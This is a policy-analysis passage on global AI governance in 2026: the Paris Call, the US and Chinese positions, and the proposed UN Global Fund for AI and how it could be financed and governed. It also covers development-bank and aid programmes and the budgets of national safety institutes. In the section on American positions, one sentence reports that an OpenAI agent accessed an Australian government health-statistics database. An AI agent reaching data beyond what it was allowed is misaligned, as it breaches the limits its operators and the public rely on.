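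Governments and companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including a plan to publish comparable test results. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep a way to shut down any model they control, even during training and internal use.

Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing practices, so some could keep this promise without changing anything. The signatories only recognise the value of strengthening current incident-reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They also commit to following safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A government could use this wording to accept foreign standards, but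 signatories have nothing to follow yet in countries that have neither set nor recognised standards for frontier models.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It does lack legal force. But its promise of a shutdown mechanism is specific enough for a whistleblower or a journalist to show that a company has broken it, unlike most diplomatic language on AI.

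Published counts of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By the next morning the Dutch list had nine. On 23 November President Emmanuel Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. These totals are compatible because the text remained open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian statement. The 18 leaders may also represent fewer than 18 countries, since a president and a prime minister of the same country, such as Finland, might both sign.

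The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between published versions. The French presidency's version and the Dutch version both call for urgent results in "verification", meaning checks that others are keeping their promises, but the Canadian version doesn't include the word in that passage. A treaty normally has a depositary, an official who keeps the authentic text and an up-to-date list of the parties, so people can find out what each country accepted without comparing government websites.

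The third appeal came on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados hosted with the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rules.

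The Bridgetown call covers more of what Lesotho needs than the Paris text does, but it commits states to less. It is a request to start talks, with no deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for those talks.

### The American and Chinese positions

The US government objects to global governance of AI in principle. At the Security Council in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Vice President JD Vance had given one reason at a Paris summit in February 2025, saying that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes at odds with American values,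 and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them in order to shape surveillance standards.

On this view, a country that leads in AI would give rivals a say over its companies and gain little safety in return. The position still allows narrower cooperation. The Action Plan supports work among like-minded nations, and the Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States has made a limited deal with China on AI incidents.

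The concern about influence is reasonable, since any body that writes global standards will attract governments and companies that want to shape them in their own favour. But staying away does not stop others from writing standards, and it leaves American officials with less say in them. It also does not protect anyone from accidents that cross borders. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

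China argues that existing arrangements shut out most of the world. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South (the world's developing countries). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan as a step towards practising multilateralism and narrowing the digital divide. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argued that governance lags far behind the technology, is badly fragmented and seriously under-represents developing countries.

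China also wants national sovereignty to limit what international bodies can do. SESEC traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China proposed in 2023. That initiative combined respect for sovereignty with treating AI as a global public good. An organisation built on those principles can offer members training and technology, as Chinese capacity-building programmes already do, but it is unlikely to inspect Chinese laboratories.

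The complaint about representation is well founded, but it is less clear that WAICO will fix it. Most members have limited technical capacity, and SESEC asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. A founding vote gives a member less influence if only one or two members have the engineers to draft the proposals.

The two governments therefore disagree about who should belong to international bodies and how many there should be, but neither has offered to let such a body inspect its own developers.

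### Every country or a capable few

Supporters of the UN route apply the argument about consent to whole countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the General Assembly that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had the chance to shape. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

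Guterres makes the same case, noting that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That number is equal to more than half the UN's membership. It presumably leaves out discussions in the General Assembly, where every member could already speak on AI resolutions, and countries that attend a meeting may not influence it. Still, the figure shows how few governments had taken part in the earlier summits and networks.

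The opposing argument is that rules gain legitimacy by working. Political scientists call this output legitimacy and distinguish it from input legitimacy, which comes from participation. A small group of countries with testing institutes and technical staff can agree on a method, try it on real models and correct it. The UN is slower, taking nearly two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first session of the dialogue.

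Wider participation also brings more disagreement. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the General Assembly in September. South Africa wanted an African role in setting the rules, while Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models. An agreement they could all accept might require very little of them.

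The like-minded groups of 2026 have good testers, and in Paris they obtained signatures from several leading developers. But they are less capable than this suggests, because they lack the governments with legal power over most of those developers. Neither the September call nor the published lists from Paris include the United States or China.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, suggests how a small group of countries can grow. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at first, and every UN member eventually joined. The first signatories included the United States and other major producers of the harmful chemicals, and from 1990 a dedicated fund helped poorer countries pay for alternatives. AI is a harder case, because no government saw those chemicals as a source of military power, and substitutes for them were becoming available. The comparison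 still suggests that, to win wider acceptance, the Paris group would need to include the main AI-producing countries and provide money for others to take part.

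## The proposed UN Global Fund for AI and how it would raise and spend money

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and give the least prepared countries enough skills, data and computing power to begin using and governing AI. That is a much broader task than that of the Montreal Protocol's fund, which pays to replace a known list of chemicals. The Global Fund does not exist yet. On 23 November 2026, allAfrica still described it as Guterres's proposal.

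An advisory body that Guterres had set up recommended such a fund in September 2024, to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments were more cautious, and in the Global Digital Compact that month they only asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity-building. He responded in July 2025 with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). Because it was limited to voluntary options, the report could not propose a tax on technology companies, which would have been a more dependable source of money than donations.

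### What a country needs to begin

The report describes five tiers of AI maturity. A country's tier depends on its computing power, data, skilled workers, international links, national AI strategy and digital economy.

| Tier | Typical situation | What would move a country up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable internet and electricity, little usable data, few experts, usually no AI strategy | A strategy, a national AI centre and the minimum irreducible AI capacity |
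| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, trials in health, farming or education, patchy rules | More computing power and proven uses in a few priority sectors |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, a strategy in progress, some start-ups | Larger infrastructure, finance for start-ups, laws on matters such as privacy and discrimination |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use in public services and business, strong universities, working data rules | The ability to train large models and do frontier research |
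| 4, "AI developers" | Builds its own foundation models and leads research | Already at the top |

The fund would concentrate on countries in tier 0 and help those in tier 1 where appropriate. Its main goal would be to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each would need what the report calls a minimum irreducible AI capacity, meaning some skilled people, computing power, data, models to adapt, a national strategy and links to other countries. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no such strategy. Among the least developed countries, the UN's official category for the poorest, the figure was 84 per cent.

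Only part of this concerns safety. The minimum capacity is meant to let officials try AI in public services and to give local specialists a reason to stay. Legislators and regulators should also learn enough from it to write sensible rules and take part in international work on standards.

The report puts no figures on the minimum, such as how many specialists or how much computing power a country needs. It says the package should be similar in scale everywhere at first, with some variation for population and income. A donor would therefore find it hard to tell when a country had reached tier 1.

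The UN's scientific panel has since given better guidance on what to buy. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarised the panel's November brief on how countries can build AI capacity. A country can use existing systems, adapt open models (which anyone can download and modify) or build its own. The panel concluded that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. It also found that countries could adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

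This suggests a different emphasis from the 2025 report, which said it was critical for countries to establish a minimum computing infrastructure. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and a data centre in Maseru would need a steady supply of electricity. Lesotho could use a collection of chest X-rays from local patients with confirmed diagnoses for much longer, testing each new version of any TB program on it. Renting computing power is also risky, because a foreign provider can raise prices or cut off access, and patient records may have to leave the country. These risks are a good reason to keep some computing power at home, and the 2025 report said a small local facility plus cloud services might suit tier 0 countries best.

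Buying equipment and training people may achieve little if a country lacks institutions that can evaluate and govern AI, including in local languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, notes that computing power, models and training numbers are only a partial measure of capacity. Rich countries have not solved this problem either. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, relayed OECD figures showing that 83 per cent of the organisation's mostly wealthy members had bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent required a risk assessment before deployment. A fund could pay for an oversight body and still leave people unprotected if no law required anyone to consult it.

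Lesotho is already a test case for one part of the minimum. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* describes the September launch of a step-by-step method for writing a national AI strategy, with Lesotho as the first country to apply it. The method is supposed to produce a strategy that the government has adopted and costed, which would give a donor something definite to fund. Work in Lesotho starts with how to get access to computing power when energy and water are limited. Judging by the panel's findings, the country should give at least as much attention to what local data it holds and who can check it.

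### How large the gap is and how far $3 billion would go

The United Nations report argues that existing funding is likely to miss many of the countries that need it most. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the EU announced 200 billion euros of investment in AI and related projects. But several such announcements did not specify where the money would come from, and much of it was for a single country or region. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, the recent announcements might do nothing for 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

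Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap, because the returns in tiers 0 and 1 are too low for the risk. Guterres's advisory body noted that the UN's existing funds have limited expertise in AI, struggle to raise private money and do not always pay national governments directly.

The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries, or small island states. The UN has not proposed equal shares, but as an illustration, $3 billion divided equally among them would give each about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. With $1 billion, each would receive about $11 million. In Lesotho, $33 million would be about a hundred times what the National Assembly approved for the medicines authority's offices. It could transform a small regulator, but it would cover little of the cost of a national data centre and its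 power supply.

Equal shares would also make little sense. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get more than $3,000 per person, and Ethiopia would get around 25 cents. The 92 include Singapore, a small island state but one that needs little help with AI. The fund would have to choose countries by what they lack, but the report does not list the countries in tier 0. If the fund chose 30 of the 92, $3 billion would provide $100 million each, but the other 62 would have to wait or look for money elsewhere.

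### Where the money would come from

Grants from governments and philanthropies would be the fund's main source of money. They are the simplest option, and recipients do not have to repay them. However, governments usually set aid budgets for only one or a few years at a time, and a ministry that hires engineers on a grant needs to know that it can keep paying them. The report therefore suggests several other sources.

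A group of large technology platforms could agree to donate to the fund between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, more than ten times Amazon's annual revenue, and $2 trillion at the higher rate.

Whether the idea could work depends on which transactions are relevant, and the report does not define them. Visa alone handles more than $10 trillion of payments a year. If card payments did not count, the lower rate applied to all the world's online retail sales would raise less than $1 billion a year.

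Payment companies keep only a small share of the money they handle, so their shareholders would notice the cost. A company that kept 0.25 per cent of each payment would lose 4 per cent of its revenue at the lower rate and 20 per cent at the higher one. The report describes the cost as virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders, which may be true for a company that sells its own products.

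The report draws inspiration from Unitaid, a global health agency that has received over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. The comparison is weak because passengers have to pay the charge, which France, for example, imposed by law. In 2010, a scheme called MassiveGood invited travellers to add a small donation when they booked, but it raised very little and closed within two years. Even the compulsory charge has raised only about $130 million a year on average. At that rate, a fund would need over seven years to collect $1 billion.

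A more recent experiment, the Cali Fund, looks worse. It asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their turnover. Its designers mentioned the possibility of $1 billion a year, but The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that it collected $7,085 from three companies between its start in February 2025 and October 2026. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI said a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Companies also wanted safeguards on how the fund would use their money.

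Landry thought it too early to call the Cali Fund a failure. The AI proposal has one advantage over it, because a few giant platforms could agree to start paying on the same day, which would be much harder for thousands of drug, cosmetics and seed companies. But each platform could still stop paying at any time, so the AI fund could not safely promise salaries based on these donations. The report also suggests small voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, which would have the same weakness.

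**Bonds.** Donor governments could make legally binding promises to pay over many years, and a financial institution could sell bonds backed by those promises. The fund would receive the investors' money immediately, and the donors' later payments would repay the investors with interest.

Suppose that donors promised $200 million a year for 15 years, and that investors wanted 4 per cent interest. If the first payment came after one year, the amount available at the start, before fees, would be:

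$200 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $2.2 billion

Donors would pay $3 billion in total, of which nearly $800 million would be interest for getting the money early. To raise the full $3 billion up front, they would have to promise about $270 million a year. Bonds make aid available sooner but don't increase what donors give, and they work only if governments are willing to commit their successors to payments for more than a decade.

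In a debt swap, a creditor country could cancel part of a poorer country's debt if that country spends money on AI instead. The report says this would provide immediate fiscal relief, but it also calls for "equivalent investments" in AI. A government that is forgiven $50 million of debt and must then spend $50 million on AI gains no money for anything else, although the spending may at least stay in the country. If the government was never going to repay the debt, it is worse off, because it must now spend money it would otherwise have kept.

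Debt swaps can have more generous terms. In 2007 Germany cancelled 50 million euros of Indonesian debt on condition that Indonesia put half that sum into health programmes through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. An AI swap on those terms would give a poor country real debt relief, but it would still commit the country to AI spending that its parliament might rank below schools or clean water.

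The fund could combine its grants with development bank loans, so that $100 million of donations might support $300 million of projects, with the other $200 million as debt. Tier 0 countries have trouble attracting finance that must earn a return, according to the report, so these loans suit them least and would become more useful as they approached tier 2. The same limit applies to using grants to attract private investors to local AI companies, which according to the report is likely to work only once a country has the minimum capacity.

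### Who would decide and when the fund would pay

An administrator, which the United Nations report does not name, would handle the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including recipients, would guide decisions. Independent panels of specialists would assess the technical merits of each investment, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The fund would have set goals and a plan to close once it had met them.

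Under the simplest payment rule, a country would submit a proposal with its goals, activities and budget, and the fund would pay for it. This is predictable, which helps a government that has no other source of money. But it favours countries that already have officials who can write a good proposal, and it pays for activities whether or not they produce anything useful.

The alternative is payment on results, in which the fund releases money as the country meets agreed targets. This gives donors some protection against waste but shifts risk to the recipient, and a tier 0 government can't easily build a testing laboratory first and claim the cost later. A mixed grant would probably work best, paying for staff and equipment in advance and holding back the rest until the laboratory had tested something.

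Independent panels reduce the risk that donors will direct money to projects that suit them, but only if the steering committee follows the panels' advice. The report says commercial interests should not dominate the advisory group, but it includes no similar safeguard for the steering committee, which technology companies could join if they became donors.

Outsiders might also struggle to trace how grants are spent. The report proposes making contributions and decisions public, but the fund's financial reports would show only its overall spending. A newspaper in Lesotho could learn that the country had won a grant, but not how much of it went to a foreign contractor.

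### Whether the health funds are a good model

The report's main model for paying for results is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. National committees design the programmes and independent experts review the proposals. Recipients must meet targets and use the money properly to receive further payments.

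Much of this would suit an AI fund, which could use national committees to keep foreign donors from deciding what a country needs, and expert panels to reject bad projects. But the report's list of features to copy leaves out the Global Fund's inspector general, an independent office that investigates fraud and misuse. An AI fund would need such an office at least as much, because few officials in a tier 0 country could tell whether a supplier had overcharged them for computing services.

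The two funds would also differ in size and duration. The Global Fund has paid out an average of nearly $3 billion a year for more than two decades. The AI fund is meant to spend about that much in total and then close. The countries it helped would still have to pay for staff, electricity and software every year, either with their own money or by persuading a development bank that they had become less risky to lend to.

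Measuring results is the hardest part to copy. A health fund can count children vaccinated or patients treated, and medical trials have already shown roughly what each vaccine or treatment achieves. Even then, the counts can be wrong. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, once paid governments $20 for every additional child they immunised. Stephen Lim and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2008 that official figures implied nearly 14 million additional children but household surveys supported only about 7.4 million, so Gavi had paid almost twice what the surveys justified.

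AI capacity has no agreed unit of measurement, and there is no household survey to catch exaggerated claims. The United Nations report suggests milestones for debt swaps such as building basic computing infrastructure, training a set number of professionals or writing a national strategy. These can be counted, but a government could achieve them without making any service better or safer. The report relies on a similar count when it praises a German training course for officials because over 87 per cent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". No single official implements a national strategy, and the figure does not show whether the strategies changed anything.

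The comparison holds better for narrow tasks. The fund could pay Lesotho's future regulator for choosing a cut-off score for TB software based on local X-rays, once an outside laboratory had checked a sample of the results. It could pay again if clinics then found more cases without sending too many healthy people for tests. That outcome matters to patients, and the panel's brief found documented benefits from task-specific AI in health and agriculture. A similar measure would be harder to find for the broader aim of helping legislators understand AI, so the fund would have to pay for much of that work without proof of results.

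Gavi is also the model for the bonds. Donors make binding promises lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns them into bonds, and Gavi receives the proceeds at once. According to the UN report, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. Paying interest to get the money sooner made sense because a child who misses a vaccine may die of the disease before the donor's next payment arrives.

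The case for borrowing is weaker for AI equipment. The report argues that bonds would particularly suit large investments such as data centres, because these need a lot of money upfront and bring lasting benefits. The building may last, but donors paying over 15 years would still be paying for chips that the country had replaced perhaps twice. Borrowing makes more sense for training and data, because engineers who qualify this year can train others and a well-kept dataset remains useful as models change.

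### What has happened since the appeal

Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of the range in his report, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He called this less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Alphabet. The comparison also shows that the obstacle is willingness to pay. Guterres said he was making the appeal "encouraged by the General Assembly", but this encouragement did not oblige any member to contribute.

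In July Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He asked governments to support both the fund and a UN-backed network of national AI centres. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for the network, but nominating a centre costs a government much less than contributing to a fund.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* noted calls at the July dialogue for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. In November, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the Bridgetown summit had urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs),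 the chips that run most AI. Sharing would be cheaper than building a small cluster in every country, leaving more of any fund for data and staff. But the countries in each pool would have to agree where to put the chips and who could use them first.

UN processes have made little progress toward raising the money. The UN's *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks this part of the Global Digital Compact, lists one milestone, the submission of Guterres's report, and marks it as completed. When governments reviewed the UN's wider digital policies in December 2025, they split over AI, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The G77, a group of developing countries, wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity, while the EU and others wanted to keep to the Compact's approach. The final text mostly followed the EU's preference. It also invited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology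 agency, to set up a task force on gaps in digital finance, which will report in 2027, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

Even attending meetings is a problem for some countries. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Travel and preparation for a two-day meeting would cost a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

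### Objections and replies

Donors have less money to give. Pollard (2026), in *New humanitarian players hit UN sidelines in search of galvanizing force*, described recent sharp declines in aid from some of the richest countries to poorer ones. Established funds are also missing their targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria sought $18 billion at its fundraising summit in November 2025 and raised about $11 billion. A year later, the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received about $50 million at the UN climate conference in Türkiye, around a sixth of its annual target, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026). The United States and Britain were among the wealthy countries that made no new pledge.

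If aid budgets are fixed, money for AI may reduce spending on medicine or food. The United Nations report argues that cutting investment now would be short-sighted because AI will affect economies for decades, and that poorer countries will become new markets. This argument is reasonable for tools with proven benefits, such as software that finds TB in a clinic with no radiologist, but less convincing for general computing power that a country may not yet have the staff or electricity to use. A fund could address much of the concern about displaced aid by starting with services that already work and improving their data and oversight.

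The American government is unlikely to contribute to the fund because it is hostile to global governance. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He was not speaking about the fund, which would have no power over American companies and might win them customers. But the UN report also expresses hope that the fund will promote common approaches to governance, which a sceptical government could see as indirect regulation. A fund limited to skills, data and public services would be easier to defend in Washington, but it would do less to align countries' safety rules.

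Another objection is that the world already has too many funds. The UN report acknowledges that new funds can duplicate each other's staff, compete for donors and leave behind many small trials that nobody expands. It proposes a platform where funders would share their plans, agree on common measures and look for gaps, while keeping control of their own money. The platform would help even if the Global Fund for AI never opened. Without it, a large donor can act alone, as the Gates Foundation did in September 2026 when it promoted a commitment to AI tools for farmers, teachers and health workers. The commitment was $1 billion, equal to the UN's lowest target for the whole fund. A foundation can also move faster than a committee of governments, although recipients have less say in what it funds.

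The companies that could give the most have a commercial interest in doing so. The report suggests that they could provide computing credits or training at reduced prices in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Free credits would let a health ministry start quickly, but it might then build its systems around one company's services and face the full price when the credits ran out. The programme for the launch of Lesotho's strategy project listed a panellist from G42, an Emirati company that builds data centres, and a moderator from Microsoft. Their knowledge is useful to a country with few specialists of its own, but the country would be safer if it also had an independent adviser and insisted on being able to move its data and models to another supplier.

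## Other public funders of AI capacity: development banks, aid agencies and rival powers

Development banks, aid agencies and individual governments run or plan AI programmes in poorer countries. On paper, they offer far more than the $3 billion Guterres wants, but much of the total is loans or export credit, and some is a target that nobody has yet funded.

| Channel | Stated size | Position in late 2026 |
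|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative (African Development Bank and UN Development Programme) | $1 billion a year for ten years | Due to begin in five countries; still inviting funders |
| AI for Development (Canada and the UK) | £63.6 million over five years | At work since 2024, with university labs and policy hubs |
| World Bank digital programme for eastern and southern Africa | $2.48 billion over eight years | Approved in 2024, mainly for internet access and digital services |
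| Chinese finance for Africa | 360 billion yuan over three years, for all purposes | Promised in 2024, with no separate sum for AI |
| American AI Exports Program | No fixed sum | Federal loans and guarantees to help sell American systems |
| South Korea's Global AI Hub | Not stated | Proposed in September 2026 |

### Targets, loans and grants

In February 2026 the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and private companies launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They hoped to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 for data, computing power, skills, ethical governance, new businesses and regional infrastructure, according to Channel Africa. In October UNDP (2026) announced that the work would begin in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027. UNDP and the bank would study each country's opportunities, prepare projects and then bring in governments and investors to fund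 them. UNDP reported no payments to any project. The expected benefit was now 25 million jobs, compared with as many as 40 million in February.

Because the plan depends partly on private investors, countries in the UN's lowest tier of AI maturity would probably be the last to benefit. In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund for African AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Africa now has three proposed or promised AI schemes of $10 billion or more, including the $60 billion fund promised at a 2025 summit.

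World Bank lending is more dependable, because the bank has its own capital and signs an agreement with each borrower. Its internet access programme for eastern and southern Africa could cover up to 15 countries, starting with Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. This is useful because most uses of AI need internet access, but little of the money concerns AI itself. The bank pays out each approved loan as the work proceeds, so a country waits years to receive the full amount. The poorest countries get grants or very cheap loans, and the rest must repay with interest.

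AI for Development is much smaller but has reported results. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, started it with Sweden in 2020. According to IDRC, the first phase cost 20 million Canadian dollars and supported three policy research hubs, three university labs and nearly 100 local innovations. Britain became the main partner in 2024. IDRC first described the new phase as a 70-million-dollar partnership and later put it at 110 million (IDRC, 2025).

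The British foreign ministry's *AI for Development* (FCDO, 2025), a review of the programme's first year, counted 12 labs at public universities in 11 African countries. Researchers the programme supports had helped draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. The programme's innovations had reached only 1,100 people, through maternal and reproductive health projects carried over from the first phase. That is a fair result for a year spent mostly on setting up, but even a working programme is still far from helping a whole population.

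British funding is becoming scarcer. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide*, found one budget line for digital development in the ministry's published plans, worth £70 million over three years. The first-year amount is £24 million out of £6.8 billion, or about 0.35 per cent. The AI for Development programme may take about half of the line, though the ministry has not published which line funds it. Country budgets can also pay for digital work, but Britain has cut its direct aid to Africa by 56 per cent from the 2024/25 level. Britain still promises to help at least ten countries build AI regulatory frameworks by 2030. Vota worries that ministries in countries such as Kenya and Ghana will plan around such promises and discover the funding gap only when the work is due to start.

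China includes AI in much larger packages. In September 2024 President Xi Jinping promised African countries 360 billion yuan, about $50 billion, over three years. Credit lines made up 210 billion, assistance 80 billion and investment by Chinese companies 70 billion. The same month China published an AI capacity-building plan that promised ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also release capable open models, which a university in Maseru can download for free. The models may be more useful to the university than a place at a workshop, although the companies have commercial reasons for releasing them.

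The United States has largely replaced aid with export promotion. According to the FCDO review, the US aid agency, USAID, had agreed to help pay for a computing project alongside AI for Development. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, and that July President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and federal lenders can support the sale with loans and guarantees. This may greatly benefit countries with money or good credit, but it does very little for ministries that cannot afford the package.

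South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that a Global AI Hub would ensure that no country or individual missed out on AI's basic benefits, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The same month, a Korean government agency signed a three-year letter of intent with the AfDB on AI and digital cooperation (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA*). Letters of intent do not usually oblige either party to spend anything.

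### The network of national centres and help in kind

Some help does not involve money. In 2025 the United Nations invited governments to create national centres for AI cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network. A university might lend a specialist through the network, a company might donate computing time, or one government might share a dataset with another. Global Issues reported that China is among the countries that have nominated centres. China's participation is useful because few other arrangements for sharing AI expertise are open to every country.

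A centre in the network with a good laboratory could do valuable safety work, such as testing a new TB-detection program on Lesotho's own X-rays and telling the health ministry how many cases it missed. But the UN's examples of what members might share are training, computing power and datasets, so testing will happen only if a centre offers it or a country asks.

Money is more flexible than help in kind because a government can spend it on whatever it lacks, including inspectors' salaries, which donors are rarely keen to fund. Help in kind is limited to what the donor has to spare, but it can arrive faster than a grant, is harder to steal, and may bring skills that the government could not buy locally. However, its value is hard to judge. A company that counts donated computing credits at their list price, for example, reports a larger gift than the credits cost it to provide.

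A donor may also sell AI to the governments it helps. allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026) announced free AI training for public officials across Africa from the AfDB, UNDP's AI Hub for Sustainable Development, Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for civil servants. Google knows the technology well and can reach many people cheaply, but it also sells AI services to governments, which makes it an awkward choice to teach officials how to question a supplier.

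### How much pays for safety

Most of the identifiable money goes to computing power, skills and AI adoption. The exact share for safety is hard to calculate because funders tend to group regulation, research and strategy writing under one heading, such as governance.

Policy and governance is one of five areas of work in AI for Development, alongside data, skills, innovation and scaling up. The closest thing to safety testing described in the FCDO review is a lab at the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya, which mentors 13 African developers and gives its mentors a German audit tool for responsible AI. This may well improve the products, but the developers take part by choice and the lab cannot keep a bad product off the market.

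AI 10 Billion lists ethical governance among its aims, but UNDP's October examples are all uses of AI: advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories and decision support for clinics. Clinical decision support is the kind of product that needs a regulator. If the initiative pays for the software without anyone funding a regulator, it will widen the gap that Lesotho already has.

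Governments make similar choices when they spend their own money. India's AI programme, approved in 2024, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. About 44 per cent is for computing power and 0.2 per cent is for "safe and trusted AI", the part of the programme under which India set up its AI safety institute. So donors are not solely responsible for the imbalance, and a recipient free to spend a grant as it liked might also buy chips first.

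The budgets of national institutes give some idea of what testing costs.

| Institute | Public funding | Approximate US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26 | More than 80 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in the 2024 budget year, under its earlier name | 10 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years from 2024 | 7 million |
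| India's AI safety institute | About 205 million rupees over five years for the whole "safe and trusted AI" part | 0.5 million |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | 50 million Singapore dollars in 2022 for the research centre that now houses it | No comparable annual figure |

The British institute's budget for one year is larger than AI for Development's budget for five. The institute needs this money because it tests frontier models and competes with AI companies for staff. Lesotho does not need to do either, so the American and Canadian budgets are a better guide to what a shared African testing centre might cost. One per cent of AI 10 Billion's annual target would provide $10 million, as much as the American centre received. Several small regulators could share the African centre, provided that each had the legal power to act on its findings.

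Training for regulators can be very short. The news site iAfrica described a two-day course in Cairo, run by UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association, for senior officials and regulators from Egypt and four other countries. In that time, officials can learn what to ask a supplier, but they probably can't learn how to check the answers.

### How aid carries suppliers and rules

The most direct condition is tying, which requires the recipient to spend the aid on goods or services from the donor's country. The OECD has estimated that tying raises the cost of a project by 15 to 30 per cent, because the recipient cannot look for a better price elsewhere. China's cheap state loans usually require that at least half of the purchases come from China. American export support is tied by design, since its purpose is to sell American systems. The World Bank, by contrast, opens its larger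 contracts to bidders from nearly every country.

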